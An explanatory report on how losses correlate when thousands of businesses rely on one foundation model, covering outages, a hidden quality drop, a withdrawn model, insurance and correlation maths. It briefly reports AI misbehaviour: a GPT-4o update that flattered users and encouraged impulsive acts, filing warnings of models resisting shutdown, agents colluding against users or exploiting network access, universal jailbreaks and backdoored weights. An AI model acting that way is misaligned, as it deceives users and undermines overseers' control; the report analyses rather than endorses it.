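# Aggregate risk from many downstream deployers of one foundation model

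## What is added up when many businesses rely on one AI model?

A foundation model is a large AI model that one company trains on broad data and that others adapt for many uses, from answering customers to reading insurance claims. Most businesses that want such a model rent it from a developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They send text or images over the internet, and the developer runs the model and charges for the answers. A deployer is a business or public body that uses the model in its own product or process. Aggregate risk concerns the combined losses of all of a model's deployers. It depends on how often many of them lose money, or do harm, at the same time and for the same reason, which no deployer can tell from its own records.

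### From the developer to the customer

Podium sells software to small local businesses. Its main AI product, Jerry, is an agent, meaning a program that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI describes Jerry as conversing with customers, following each business's policies, and scheduling and confirming appointments. According to Podium's *BUILDING ON OPEN AI*, Jerry runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and Podium equips more than 10,000 businesses.

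Suppose a customer with a broken boiler writes to a repair firm. The company that supplies the firm's software adds the firm's opening hours and rules to the message and sends everything to the developer's model. The model returns a reply and a proposed booking, which the software enters in the firm's calendar. If the developer updates the model and it starts misreading dates, the engineer turns up on the wrong day. The customer spends a cold night, the firm refunds a call-out fee, and the developer may not hear of the fault for a while. An outage of the model would affect the same businesses and customers. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* points out that an agent connected to a single model provider has that provider's uptime and performance. Salesforce sells a backup system, but this point is not in dispute.

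Under the definitions in the EU's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, Podium would be a "downstream provider" because it builds a system around someone else's model, and the repair firm would be a "deployer" because it uses that system under its own authority. In the broader sense, both are deployers. OpenAI has one customer here, but the public deals with 10,000 firms, so counting the developer's contracts can badly understate how many businesses a fault would reach.

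The chains of dependence also change over time. OpenAI's *1 million businesses putting AI to work*, from November 2025, called its models the backbone of Fin, a customer-service agent from the company Intercom. Verdict's *Salesforce to acquire Fin for $3.6bn to expand AI agent services* reports that Fin ran on the company's own model, Apex, by the time Salesforce agreed to buy the business. Anyone adding up exposure from a year-old customer list would have wrongly counted Fin's 30,000 customers as relying on OpenAI's models.

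Some of the exposure comes from internal uses that customers never see. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) considers insurers that use foundation models in their own calculations. A shared model that analyzes maps and images might wrongly assess one type of building in every insurer's portfolio, or a language model might classify a threatened lawsuit as one already filed. Buying from several vendors does not prevent these shared errors if the vendors have all built on the same model.

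### The same average, different bad years

Take 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance in any year of a failure that costs it $100,000. The figures are illustrative, though the head count is not far-fetched. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. (That is what they paid, of course, not what they stood to lose.)

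The expected loss is the average over many imagined years. For one deployer it is 1% of $100,000, or $1,000. For all of them it is

10,000 × 0.01 × $100,000 = $10 million a year.

The averages add up to $10 million whether the deployers fail on separate occasions or all on the same afternoon.

Failures are independent when one deployer's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail. If they are independent, about 100 deployers fail in a typical year. The variance of that number is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99, so the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 10 failures, or $1 million. The total loss is between $8 million and $12 million in roughly nineteen years out of twenty, which is predictable enough to budget for.

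Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than they would if they were independent. In the extreme case, one fault in the shared model causes every failure, so there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 deployers lose $100,000 each, and otherwise nobody loses anything.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Typical year | about $10 million | nothing |
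| Standard deviation | about $1 million | about $100 million |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | about $13 million | $1 billion |

Each deployer's odds of a loss are the same in both columns, so its own loss history can't show which column applies to it. The history of the whole population can also mislead, because under the shared fault there is about a 90% chance of ten straight years without a loss, which would look like an excellent safety record.

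Actual faults will mostly fall between the two columns, because a fault in a model seldom affects every deployer. Suppose half of each deployer's 1% risk comes from its own mistakes, and the other half from a shared fault that occurs one year in ten and affects 5% of deployers. The average annual loss is still $10 million, but losses are about $5 million in nine years out of ten and about $55 million in the tenth.

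Insurers depend on the independent case in the first column. If policyholders' losses are independent, a hundred times as many deployers would mean only ten times the spread in total losses, so by the law of large numbers the loss per deployer becomes easier to predict as the pool grows. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list independence of losses among six conditions that make a risk insurable. They judge that reliance on a few foundation models breaks this condition, because everyone who uses a failed model has grounds for a claim at once. Enlarging the pool does not remove this shared risk. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, likewise predicts that the correlated part of the risk persists as the number of agents grows.

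A shared shock can raise every user's costs at once, even though the model may still complete each task. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) treats software subscriptions with capped AI use as a kind of insurance contract, and starts by assuming that users' costs vary independently. It then gives an exception: a drop in model quality that makes the model use more tokens (the fragments of text that developers count to measure use) on every task, so that all users' costs rise together.

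### Three ways for losses to coincide

The shared model is one of several causes of joint losses. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the risk that one cause will produce claims from many policyholders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include insurers, AI researchers and staff of AI developers, sorts the sources of this risk under three headings.

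A *single point of failure* is a component whose failure brings down whatever relies on it. The foundation model is the obvious candidate, given that three developers supply most of the market, but the cloud company that hosts the software and the application itself can also be single points of failure. A bug in Podium's own code could leave the same 10,000 firms without service even while OpenAI's model worked perfectly. Trout and colleagues also include the retirement of a widely used model, which isn't a breakdown but can change the risks of many businesses on the same day.

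Losses can also coincide because an *outside trigger* affects deployments that share no supplier. A single appeal court ruling that widens liability for AI errors would raise the expected claims against deployers of every model. Trout and colleagues also count universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards of many different models, as outside triggers. Switching developers doesn't protect a deployer from a court ruling and gives little protection from a weakness that all the models have.

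The remaining source of risk is *interaction* between AI agents. Agents from different companies can miscoordinate, work against each other or collude against the people they serve. One agent's action can also trigger another's in a loop, as withdrawals do in a bank run. These failures can happen even when no component is faulty and each agent responds sensibly to the others.

Many agents can make the same mistake because they share a base model or because they influence one another, and the two causes are easy to confuse from outside. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes them by where the agreement comes from. Agents built on the same model can fail on the same input without communicating, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Conformity develops as agents communicate. A tester can therefore find a shared blind spot by running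 copies in isolation, but has to run the agents together to see conformity.

The headings overlap in practice. In an example from the work on insurers' models, a developer corrects a model that had underestimated flood risk in one region, and several insurers respond by raising reserves or cutting cover there at the same time. The correction to a single shared model triggers the episode, and the insurers' combined reaction causes the harm.

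Trout and colleagues call outside triggers "correlation", although all three sources produce statistically correlated losses. They use "systemic risk" only for interaction, but in the EU's AI Act the phrase means large-scale risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread along the value chain.

### Concentrated in one event, or on one party

People who call AI losses "concentrated" may mean that a few events account for most of the total, or that a few parties bear most of it. In the example of the 10,000 deployers, losses are concentrated in only one of these senses at a time. In an ordinary year of independent failures, the total comes from about 100 separate events, but 1% of the firms bear all of it. In the year of the shared failure, a single event causes the whole $1 billion loss, and every firm loses the same $100,000.

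Who finally pays depends on contracts. Leung and colleagues observe that developers offer deployers only narrow indemnities, because they will not accept open-ended liability for every use of their models. Much of the loss therefore stays with the deployer or passes to its insurer or customers. If one insurer covers all 10,000 firms, a loss spread evenly across them is concentrated again in that insurer.

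Concentration can seriously affect the people being judged even when nothing dramatic happens. If 100,000 suitable applicants each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 1% of them, there are 10,000 wrongful rejections. If the employers err independently, these rejections fall on about 9,600 people, nearly all of whom are wrongly rejected only once and still have nine other chances. If all ten employers use one model that makes the same errors each time, 1,000 people are rejected by every employer.

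Researchers use the term outcome homogenization for this pattern, in which the same people receive the same decision from systems deployed by separate organisations. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) credits Bommasani and colleagues (2022) with documenting it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses the related "component sharing hypothesis" that wide adoption of the same foundation model, or of models with the same training data, makes such exclusion worse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using one algorithm across a whole field raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and concludes that the practice is less problematic than critics have supposed. The hiring arithmetic does not settle the matter because it compares two extremes, fully independent errors and identical ones. Ten human recruiters may share prejudices, which would mean their errors are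 not independent, and ten employers who give one model different instructions will not get identical errors from it. The change in risk depends on how the overlap in errors under the model compares with the overlap under whatever it replaces, which has to be measured.

### Which harms go into the total

So far every failure has cost $100,000, so the losses have been easy to add. Actual harms are harder to add because they differ in kind. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline had to honour it and lost a sum of money. An outage is measured in lost hours of service, and the harm done by a lost hour is different for a hair salon and a hospital. Trout and colleagues also point to wrongful-death suits over AI systems. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers several such harms without saying how to weigh them against each other: death or serious harm to health,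 serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

Economists do convert some of these into money. For the attacks of September 11, 2001, Trout and colleagues give a total cost of about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $14 billion for lost lives and $42 billion for destroyed property. The total depends on the value assigned to a life. Counting only direct damage would leave out more than half of it, mostly economic activity that never took place. There is no comparable convention for valuing the loss to the 1,000 applicants whom every employer rejects, which is partly a loss of income and partly a loss of fair treatment.

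It seems safer to keep separate tallies for money, lost service, injuries and deaths, and breaches of rights, and to convert between them only when necessary for a decision. When the repair firm refunds its customer, the loss moves from the customer to the firm, so counting it for both would record it twice in the money tally.

Two questions remain once the harms are sorted. The first is how large the joint loss can become, which depends on how many deployers a single fault reaches, how strongly their failures coincide, and how much each can lose. The second is whether that loss is worse than the risk from the few large developers themselves.

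Anthropic describes the second kind of risk in its stock-market filing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns of models that resist shutdown, criminals who use its models to develop weapons or mount cyberattacks, and intruders who gain access to its models and data. Any of these could do great damage without thousands of deployers. Trout and colleagues treat catastrophes that centre on a few systems or actors as an addition to the diffuse, correlated losses downstream, but the two can overlap. Anthropic also warns in the filing that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect or remedy. Such a flaw would be in the developer's own systems and its customers' products at the same time.

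## How can one fault reach thousands of deployers at once?

Trouble with one model or one vendor can reach many businesses in six main ways. The service can stop, or it can keep running while its answers get worse. The developer can change how the model behaves, or a government can order it off the market. Businesses that download a model and build their own versions of it can inherit its weaknesses. A court can also rule against a product that many firms use.

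Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have between them had a long outage, a hidden fall in quality, a bad update and a forced withdrawal. They published accounts of all four, but none includes a figure for customers' losses, so readers have to infer these from how long each event lasted and how far it reached.

### Loss of service

Late on June 9, 2025, Pacific time, a scheduled update to the operating system on OpenAI's servers restarted the program that manages their network connections. The restart conflicted with another networking tool on the same servers, and many of them dropped off the network. Error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT users and about 25% for businesses using the API, through which a company's own software calls the model. According to OpenAI, alerts reached its engineers immediately. But they had no emergency tool for restoring the connections and had to reinstall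 the software on the affected servers, so full recovery took just over 15 hours.

The worst period ran from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. in California, which is 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. in London, so a British firm lost most of a working Tuesday while a Californian firm that opened at nine missed it.

A 25% error rate also affects deployers differently. Suppose that each request fails with probability 1/4, independently of the others. A chatbot that sends one request per reply fails a quarter of the time, and the customer asks again. An agent that needs ten successful requests in a row to complete a booking would complete only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of its bookings. If the agent's software retries each failed request up to twice, the chance that all three attempts fail is 1/64, and the agent completes about 85% of its bookings. Independence is a generous assumption, because failures in an outage cluster and retries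 add load to servers that are already short of capacity. Even so, a few lines of retry code could have made the outage much less disruptive for one deployer than for another using the same model.

The faults a business notices also depend on how it reaches the model. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, had two outages on November 13, 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*. The first began at 9:58 a.m. UTC, and for two hours users had trouble logging in to the chatbot and to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The second began at 1:09 p.m. and degraded those products and the API for about two and a half hours. A business whose software called the API directly would probably have noticed only the second. Microsoft's office software also failed worldwide that day, cutting Claude's link to customers' mail and calendars. Anthropic did not blame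 Microsoft for its own outages, but a deployer reviewing its records would have had trouble telling the causes apart.

Human review doesn't help when the model returns no answer. A deployer can limit the damage if its staff can still do the work by hand, or if it can switch to a second provider.

### A fall in quality that nobody notices

A drop in answer quality can be harder for a developer to detect than an outage, which sets off alarms. In August 2025 Claude began giving some customers worse answers, and Anthropic took weeks to establish that anything was wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the worse answers to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

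From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer documents, which gave worse answers. On August 29, a routine change in how traffic was spread across servers sent many more requests to them, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Two other bugs had appeared by then. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into code. The other sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options.

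Users began complaining in early August, but until late in the month their complaints looked no different from the usual ones. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not suggest a single cause. Anthropic deployed the first routing fix on September 4, thirty days after the error began, and finished installing it everywhere on September 18.

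Many businesses rent Claude through a cloud company instead of from Anthropic, so firms whose contracts named the same model could have been affected very differently by the faults in August. On Amazon's service, Bedrock, misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's, Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000. The bug that inserted stray characters and the one that dropped likely words affected neither platform.

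A fault can reach a much larger share of customers than of requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, although the rate never rose above 16% of requests in any hour. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, a business that sends 100 requests has a 55% chance of at least one misrouted request, if the requests are independent, and a business that sends 1,000 is almost certain to have some.

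Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too. As a result, fewer users encountered the fault than if the routing errors had been independent, but those who did could get several poor answers in a row, which is presumably harder for the model to recover from than a single one.

For this route, the model version and the way of access determine which deployers are exposed, and the volume of use determines how likely an exposed deployer is to be affected. A human reviewer would catch Thai characters in an English letter, but only a very attentive one would notice an answer that is slightly worse than last week's.

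### A change of behaviour

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version worked, but it was sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI reversed the release later that month.

The cause was in how OpenAI trains its models. The model writes answers, a set of scoring signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early view that several changes that had each looked useful alone together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

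Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see the problem in users' reactions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

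Because the new version was working as trained, it reached everyone who used it, not just the 0.8% who were routed to a bad server. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time. It is much less clear how many deployers the change reached. OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, describes the ChatGPT model as a custom GPT-4o. Businesses that called other versions through the API probably kept the old behaviour, so the event is weak evidence of joint losses among businesses, though it is good evidence of how quickly a change can spread.

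If the same change had come through the API, its effect on each deployer would have depended on whether the deployer stayed on a fixed model version or took updates automatically, and on the deployer's own instructions to the model. OpenAI first responded by changing the standing instructions, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. A deployer whose instructions already demanded blunt, factual answers might have seen little flattery, but it would have had to check for itself, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

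### Forced withdrawal

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both for every customer that day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that its other models stayed available.

The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so American customers lost the models as well. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, several less capable models could identify the same software weaknesses. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on June 26. The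 controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Customers on Anthropic's own platform got Fable 5 back before those on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The previous August, though, renting through a cloud company had protected customers from most of the bad answers, so neither type of access is safer in general.

Fable 5 also behaved a little differently when it returned, because Anthropic had added a filter. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A software firm could therefore have lost the model for nearly three weeks and then had to retest its product.

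The event probably caused much less disruption than its reach suggests. Anthropic had released the two models on June 9, so no business could have depended on them for more than three days. The company wrote of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but most of them could have gone back to older models. Withdrawing a model that firms had spent a year building around would be more disruptive, but the June episode provides no basis for estimating how much.

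The US government could force another AI model offline. In *Machine State of Mind*, a report from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum call the Anthropic case the first time the government directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement as a fragile truce. How a shutdown affects a deployer depends almost entirely on which model version it uses. A firm that has tuned its instructions and tests to the withdrawn model is hit harder, because it has more to redo on another.

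### A weakness that adapted versions inherit

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run a copy. Deployers often fine-tune their copies, which means training them further on examples from their own business. Fine-tuning on insurance claims mostly changes how the model handles insurance claims, so a weakness elsewhere in the original can survive. The same weakness can then end up in thousands of products that seem unrelated.

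Matthew Berninger, a cyber analyst at the broker Marsh McLennan, compares renting a model to going to a store, where a business can't get what it needs if the store is shut. A business that downloads a model with a bug or a hidden backdoor, he says, has brought the problem into its own house. The comparison appears in *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society, a body of insurance mathematicians.

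The two arrangements also differ in how a fault is fixed. Anthropic could correct its routing error centrally, though that took a month. The publisher of a downloaded model can issue a better version, but it may not know who the deployers are, and each of them has to hear of the new version, install it and repeat its own fine-tuning. On the other hand, a developer's outage can't stop a copy that runs on the deployer's own machines, and a government would find it much harder to recall thousands of copies than to have Anthropic switch off a service.

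Laux and colleagues point out that programmers who use AI will tend to rely on the same libraries of ready-made code, so a flaw in one library would expose more companies. Such a flaw stays in the finished software even after the programmers switch to another model.

This route has the least evidence. Laux and colleagues list poisoning and other compromise of a foundation model among their scenarios, but the only incident they give for that group is the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which involved no tampering. The nearest precedent in the CAS article is a 2024 attack on data stored by customers of the hosting company Snowflake, which affected at least 100 customers. A company that hosts many businesses' data for AI use could be a similar target.

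The number of deployers affected would depend on how many products are built on the flawed version and whether each product's fine-tuning happened to remove the flaw. A deployer can check whether its own product is built on that version only if its software supplier tells it which base model the product uses.

### A ruling on one vendor's system

In 2023, job applicants sued Workday, which sells personnel and payroll software, alleging that its AI screening features disadvantaged Black, female, disabled and older applicants across multiple employers. Judge Rita Lin let most of the disputed claims proceed on June 22, 2026, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. Workday says the claims are false. The case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns specialised screening tools, but a lawsuit over a shared foundation model would raise many of the same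 questions.

The applicants want to sue as a class that could include millions of people. Lawyers at Duane Morris explain the applicants' reasoning in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Because Workday gave all its customers the same screening system, the applicants argue, a court can decide once for everybody whether that system discriminates. Workday responded in two filings on November 10, 2026, arguing that two different companies had built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, that each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that recruiters make the decisions.

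The two sides disagree about whether the rejections at hundreds of employers are correlated. The rejections share one cause if the software determines the outcome. If each employer's settings and recruiters determine it, the causes are separate and the court would have to examine them job by job.

The filings also show that a vendor's customer list can overstate how many organisations a fault reaches. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's claim that, among the employers in the applicants' own declarations, 112 had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, which puts the share at about 18%. If the same share held for all customers, a customer count would overstate the exposure about fivefold, but these employers are not a random sample and the court has not ruled on the figures.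 Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* adds that, by Workday's account, most customers have never used the feature that compares an applicant's skills with the job's requirements.

A legal loss builds up slowly. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so years can pass before anyone complains. By then, correcting the software won't undo the decisions behind the claims. The proposed classes in the Workday case cover six years of applications, and more than 15,000 people have joined the age claims. On March 9, 2027, the judge will hear the applicants' motion to sue as a class, which Workday opposes, and Workday's motion to stop the age claims from going ahead as a group. No court has awarded damages.

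A ruling against Workday could also encourage claims against its competitors and their customers. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports research in which the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen likewise warn that losses can spread even when clients use different providers.

### From a wrong answer to a loss

A fault in a model's answers costs a deployer money only if a person or a system acts on them. Laux and colleagues distinguish cases where the AI gives bad information to a person, who then decides, from cases where the AI itself decides. In one of their examples of the first kind, the consultancy Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that had cost about A$440,000, because GPT-4o had invented citations, experts and a legal quotation. Every firm that used the model for research ran the same risk of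 false references, but whether it lost money depended on whether somebody looked them up.

A hypothetical example shows how checking affects the total harm from a shared fault. Suppose the fault reaches 1,000 deployers, each of which makes 1,000 decisions a day with the model, and 2% of those decisions are wrong. Each deployer then has 20 errors a day. At 900 of the deployers, staff check every decision and catch nine errors in ten, so 1,800 errors a day get through. The other 100 deployers let the model act alone and 2,000 get through, so a tenth of the deployers produce more than half of the harm.

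The calculation overstates how well the checkers work, because it assumes that they catch the same share of errors whatever the fault. Staff who are used to a reliable model may accept a plausible mistake, and they may all accept the same one.

More firms may join the unchecked group as agents take on more work. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security weaknesses. The agent has permission to be there, but it could exploit a weakness instead and expose private data. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* argues that the more authority companies give their agents, the harder the consequences are to insure.

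### Is a model a single point of failure?

Insurers estimate rare losses that hit many policyholders at once with catastrophe models, which are computer simulations of events such as hurricanes or widespread cyberattacks. In cyber models, something counts as a single point of failure only if its failure could disrupt business at many companies. Analysts from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argued in 2025 that AI did not yet meet this criterion.

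According to CAS, Rich McCauley, who advises the firm's clients on catastrophe models, supported their case by saying that businesses did not use AI widely enough for a failure to affect many of them, or that AI did not affect enough of their revenue. The firm consulted two leading suppliers of cyber catastrophe models, CyberCube and Cyence, and both agreed. They expected AI to make ordinary attacks more frequent and more severe. Berninger thought this might come to resemble a joint loss if an attacker who used to manage ten attacks a week could now manage a hundred. He also accepted that an outage of ChatGPT might pose some accumulation risk.

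CyberCube has since changed its position. Its framework, released on September 1, 2026, treats AI as a single point of failure outright. One of the framework's six groups of events covers the compromise, revocation or failure of technology that AI products rely on. Laux and colleagues write that thousands of organisations now depend on a handful of foundation models, and that an event of this kind could affect every user of a model at once.

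The change seems justified on the test of breadth. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, and the events of 2025 and 2026 show that one company's mistake, or one government letter, can affect all of a model's customers within hours. Revocation is the more interesting addition. An insurer that considers only breakdowns and attacks would miss it, because a model can be working perfectly when customers lose access to it.

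It is still unclear how much revenue businesses would lose if a model they share went down. CyberCube's framework attaches no probabilities or loss estimates to its events, and CyberCube acknowledges that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. If most businesses can manage without their model for a day, an outage that affects many of them may not cause a large loss. The 15-hour outage of June 2025 is consistent with that, though businesses have handed much more work to AI since then.

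By early December 2026 no insurer had publicly reported a very large claim total from the failure of a shared AI model, and the industry's recent statements were still warnings. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in September the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM included an outage at a critical AI provider among four loss scenarios, without naming the policies that would pay. In November, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026) covered a similar warning from the broker Aon. CyberCube's catalogue contains some large sums, including Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors and a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash, but each fell on one company for its own conduct.

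The lack of a large insured loss is limited reassurance, because insurance explicitly covers so little of this risk. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings* that the research institute RAND found most insurers' policies do not mention AI losses. Where specific cover exists, the limits are low. Munich Re's policy against model errors pays at most $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now. An outage that cost 10,000 firms $5,000 each would be a $50 million loss, but if few of the firms had cover for it, insurers' accounts would show very little of that loss.

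## How does a shared fault change the total loss?

In the earlier example, 10,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. Their expected total loss is $10 million a year, whether or not their failures are correlated. The standard deviation of the total is about $1 million if they fail independently and about $100 million if they all fail together. Between those extremes, it depends on the pairwise correlation between failures, written as ρ (rho) in the formulas below.

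### Small correlations in a large population

Let p be each deployer's chance of failing in a year, and p₂ the chance that two particular deployers both fail. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, give the correlation between two such failures as

ρ = (p₂ − p²) / (p − p²).

The numerator is the gap between the actual chance of a joint failure and p², the chance under independence. The denominator scales the gap so that ρ is 1 when the two always fail together. If p is 1% and ρ is 0.05, p₂ is about 6 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If one deployer fails, the chance that another particular deployer fails in the same year rises from 1% to about 6%. Closely matched systems can have much higher correlations. Test results in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) imply a ρ of about 0.9 for two agents that run on the same model.

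The spread of the total follows in a few lines. Give each of the n deployers a variable that equals 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so that the number of failures is the sum of these variables. Each has variance p(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, each with covariance ρp(1 − p), so

variance = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

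The number of deployers multiplies ρ inside the brackets, so a correlation that looks negligible for one pair can dominate the total. For 10,000 deployers and ρ = 0.05, the bracketed term is about 501. This raises the variance from 99 to about 49,600 and the standard deviation from about 10 failures to about 223, or from $1 million to $22 million.

The effective number of deployers expresses the same result as a head count. The average loss of m independent deployers has a variance proportional to p(1 − p)/m. For the actual population the corresponding figure is p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. Setting the two equal gives

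m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

| Pairwise correlation ρ | Chance that a second deployer fails, given that one has | Standard deviation of total loss | Effective number of deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $1.0 million | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.01% | $1.4 million | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | $3.3 million | 909 |
| 0.01 | 2% | $10 million | 99 |
| 0.05 | 6% | $22 million | 20 |
| 1 | 100% | about $100 million | 1 |

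A correlation ρ of 0.0001 would be almost impossible to detect by watching any pair of deployers, but among 10,000 deployers it halves the effective number. Adding deployers doesn't help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.05 that limit is 20, and going from 10,000 deployers to 100,000 raises the effective number only from 19.96 to 19.996. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the same kind of limit for AI models that grade text. Nine of them were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could have been worth more than about 2.6.

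In the earlier example, a shared fault strikes one year in ten and affects 5% of deployers, on top of their own mistakes. This gives a ρ of only about 0.023, which is enough to reduce 10,000 deployers to about 44 effective deployers.

If some pairs of deployers are more strongly correlated than others, ρ in the formula is the average correlation over all pairs. Three equal groups of deployers on three unrelated models, with a correlation of 0.15 within each group and none between groups, have an average of 0.05. Their total loss therefore has the same standard deviation as that of one large group with a correlation of 0.05 between every pair, although the pattern of losses would be quite different. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which uses the formula for panels of AI judges, therefore adds a second measure that reflects how many separate patterns of error a panel contains.

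The effective number matches the variance of the total loss, not its full distribution. Twenty independent firms with $50 million at stake each would have the same mean and standard deviation as the 10,000 deployers at ρ = 0.05. But the twenty firms would lose nothing in 82% of years, and there is no reason to expect the same of the 10,000 deployers.

### One shared factor and everybody's own luck

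Estimating the losses in a bad year requires a model of why the failures happen together. Banks have long used a single-factor model, in which a borrower's default depends on one shared factor, usually the state of the economy, and on the borrower's own luck.

Gordy (2002), in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules*, gives the example of a borrower with a 2% chance of default in a recession, 1% in ordinary times and 0.4% in an expansion. Recessions and expansions each have a probability of one in four, so the borrower's overall chance of default is 1.1%. Suppose a bank lends to 10,000 such borrowers, who default independently of one another once the state of the economy is fixed. About 200 default in a recession, 100 in ordinary times and 40 in an expansion. Within a recession, individual luck moves the number by only about 14 either way. With a million borrowers,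 individual luck would matter a tenth as much relative to the total, but a recession would still cause twice as many defaults as ordinary times.

Gordy proves this in general. As a portfolio grows and no single loan dominates it, the share of money lost converges to its expected value given the shared factor, so the only remaining uncertainty is about that factor.

The version that Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, derives replaces the three states of the economy with a continuous scale. Each borrower i has a score

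Xᵢ = √r · Y + √(1 − r) · Zᵢ,

where Y is the shared factor, Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck, and all of them are independent draws from the standard bell curve. The borrower defaults if its score falls below a threshold c, which Vasicek sets so that the overall chance of default is p. For p = 1%, c is about −2.33. The number r, between 0 and 1, fixes how much of the score is shared.

For deployers, Y would stand for the condition of the shared model over the year, and Zᵢ for whatever is peculiar to one firm, such as its settings and how carefully its staff check the output. Once Y is fixed, the failures are independent and each deployer fails with probability

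p(Y) = N[(c − √r · Y) / √(1 − r)],

where N is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. In a very large population the share of deployers that fail is simply p(Y). The chance that this share stays at or below x is then

N[(√(1 − r) · N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √r].

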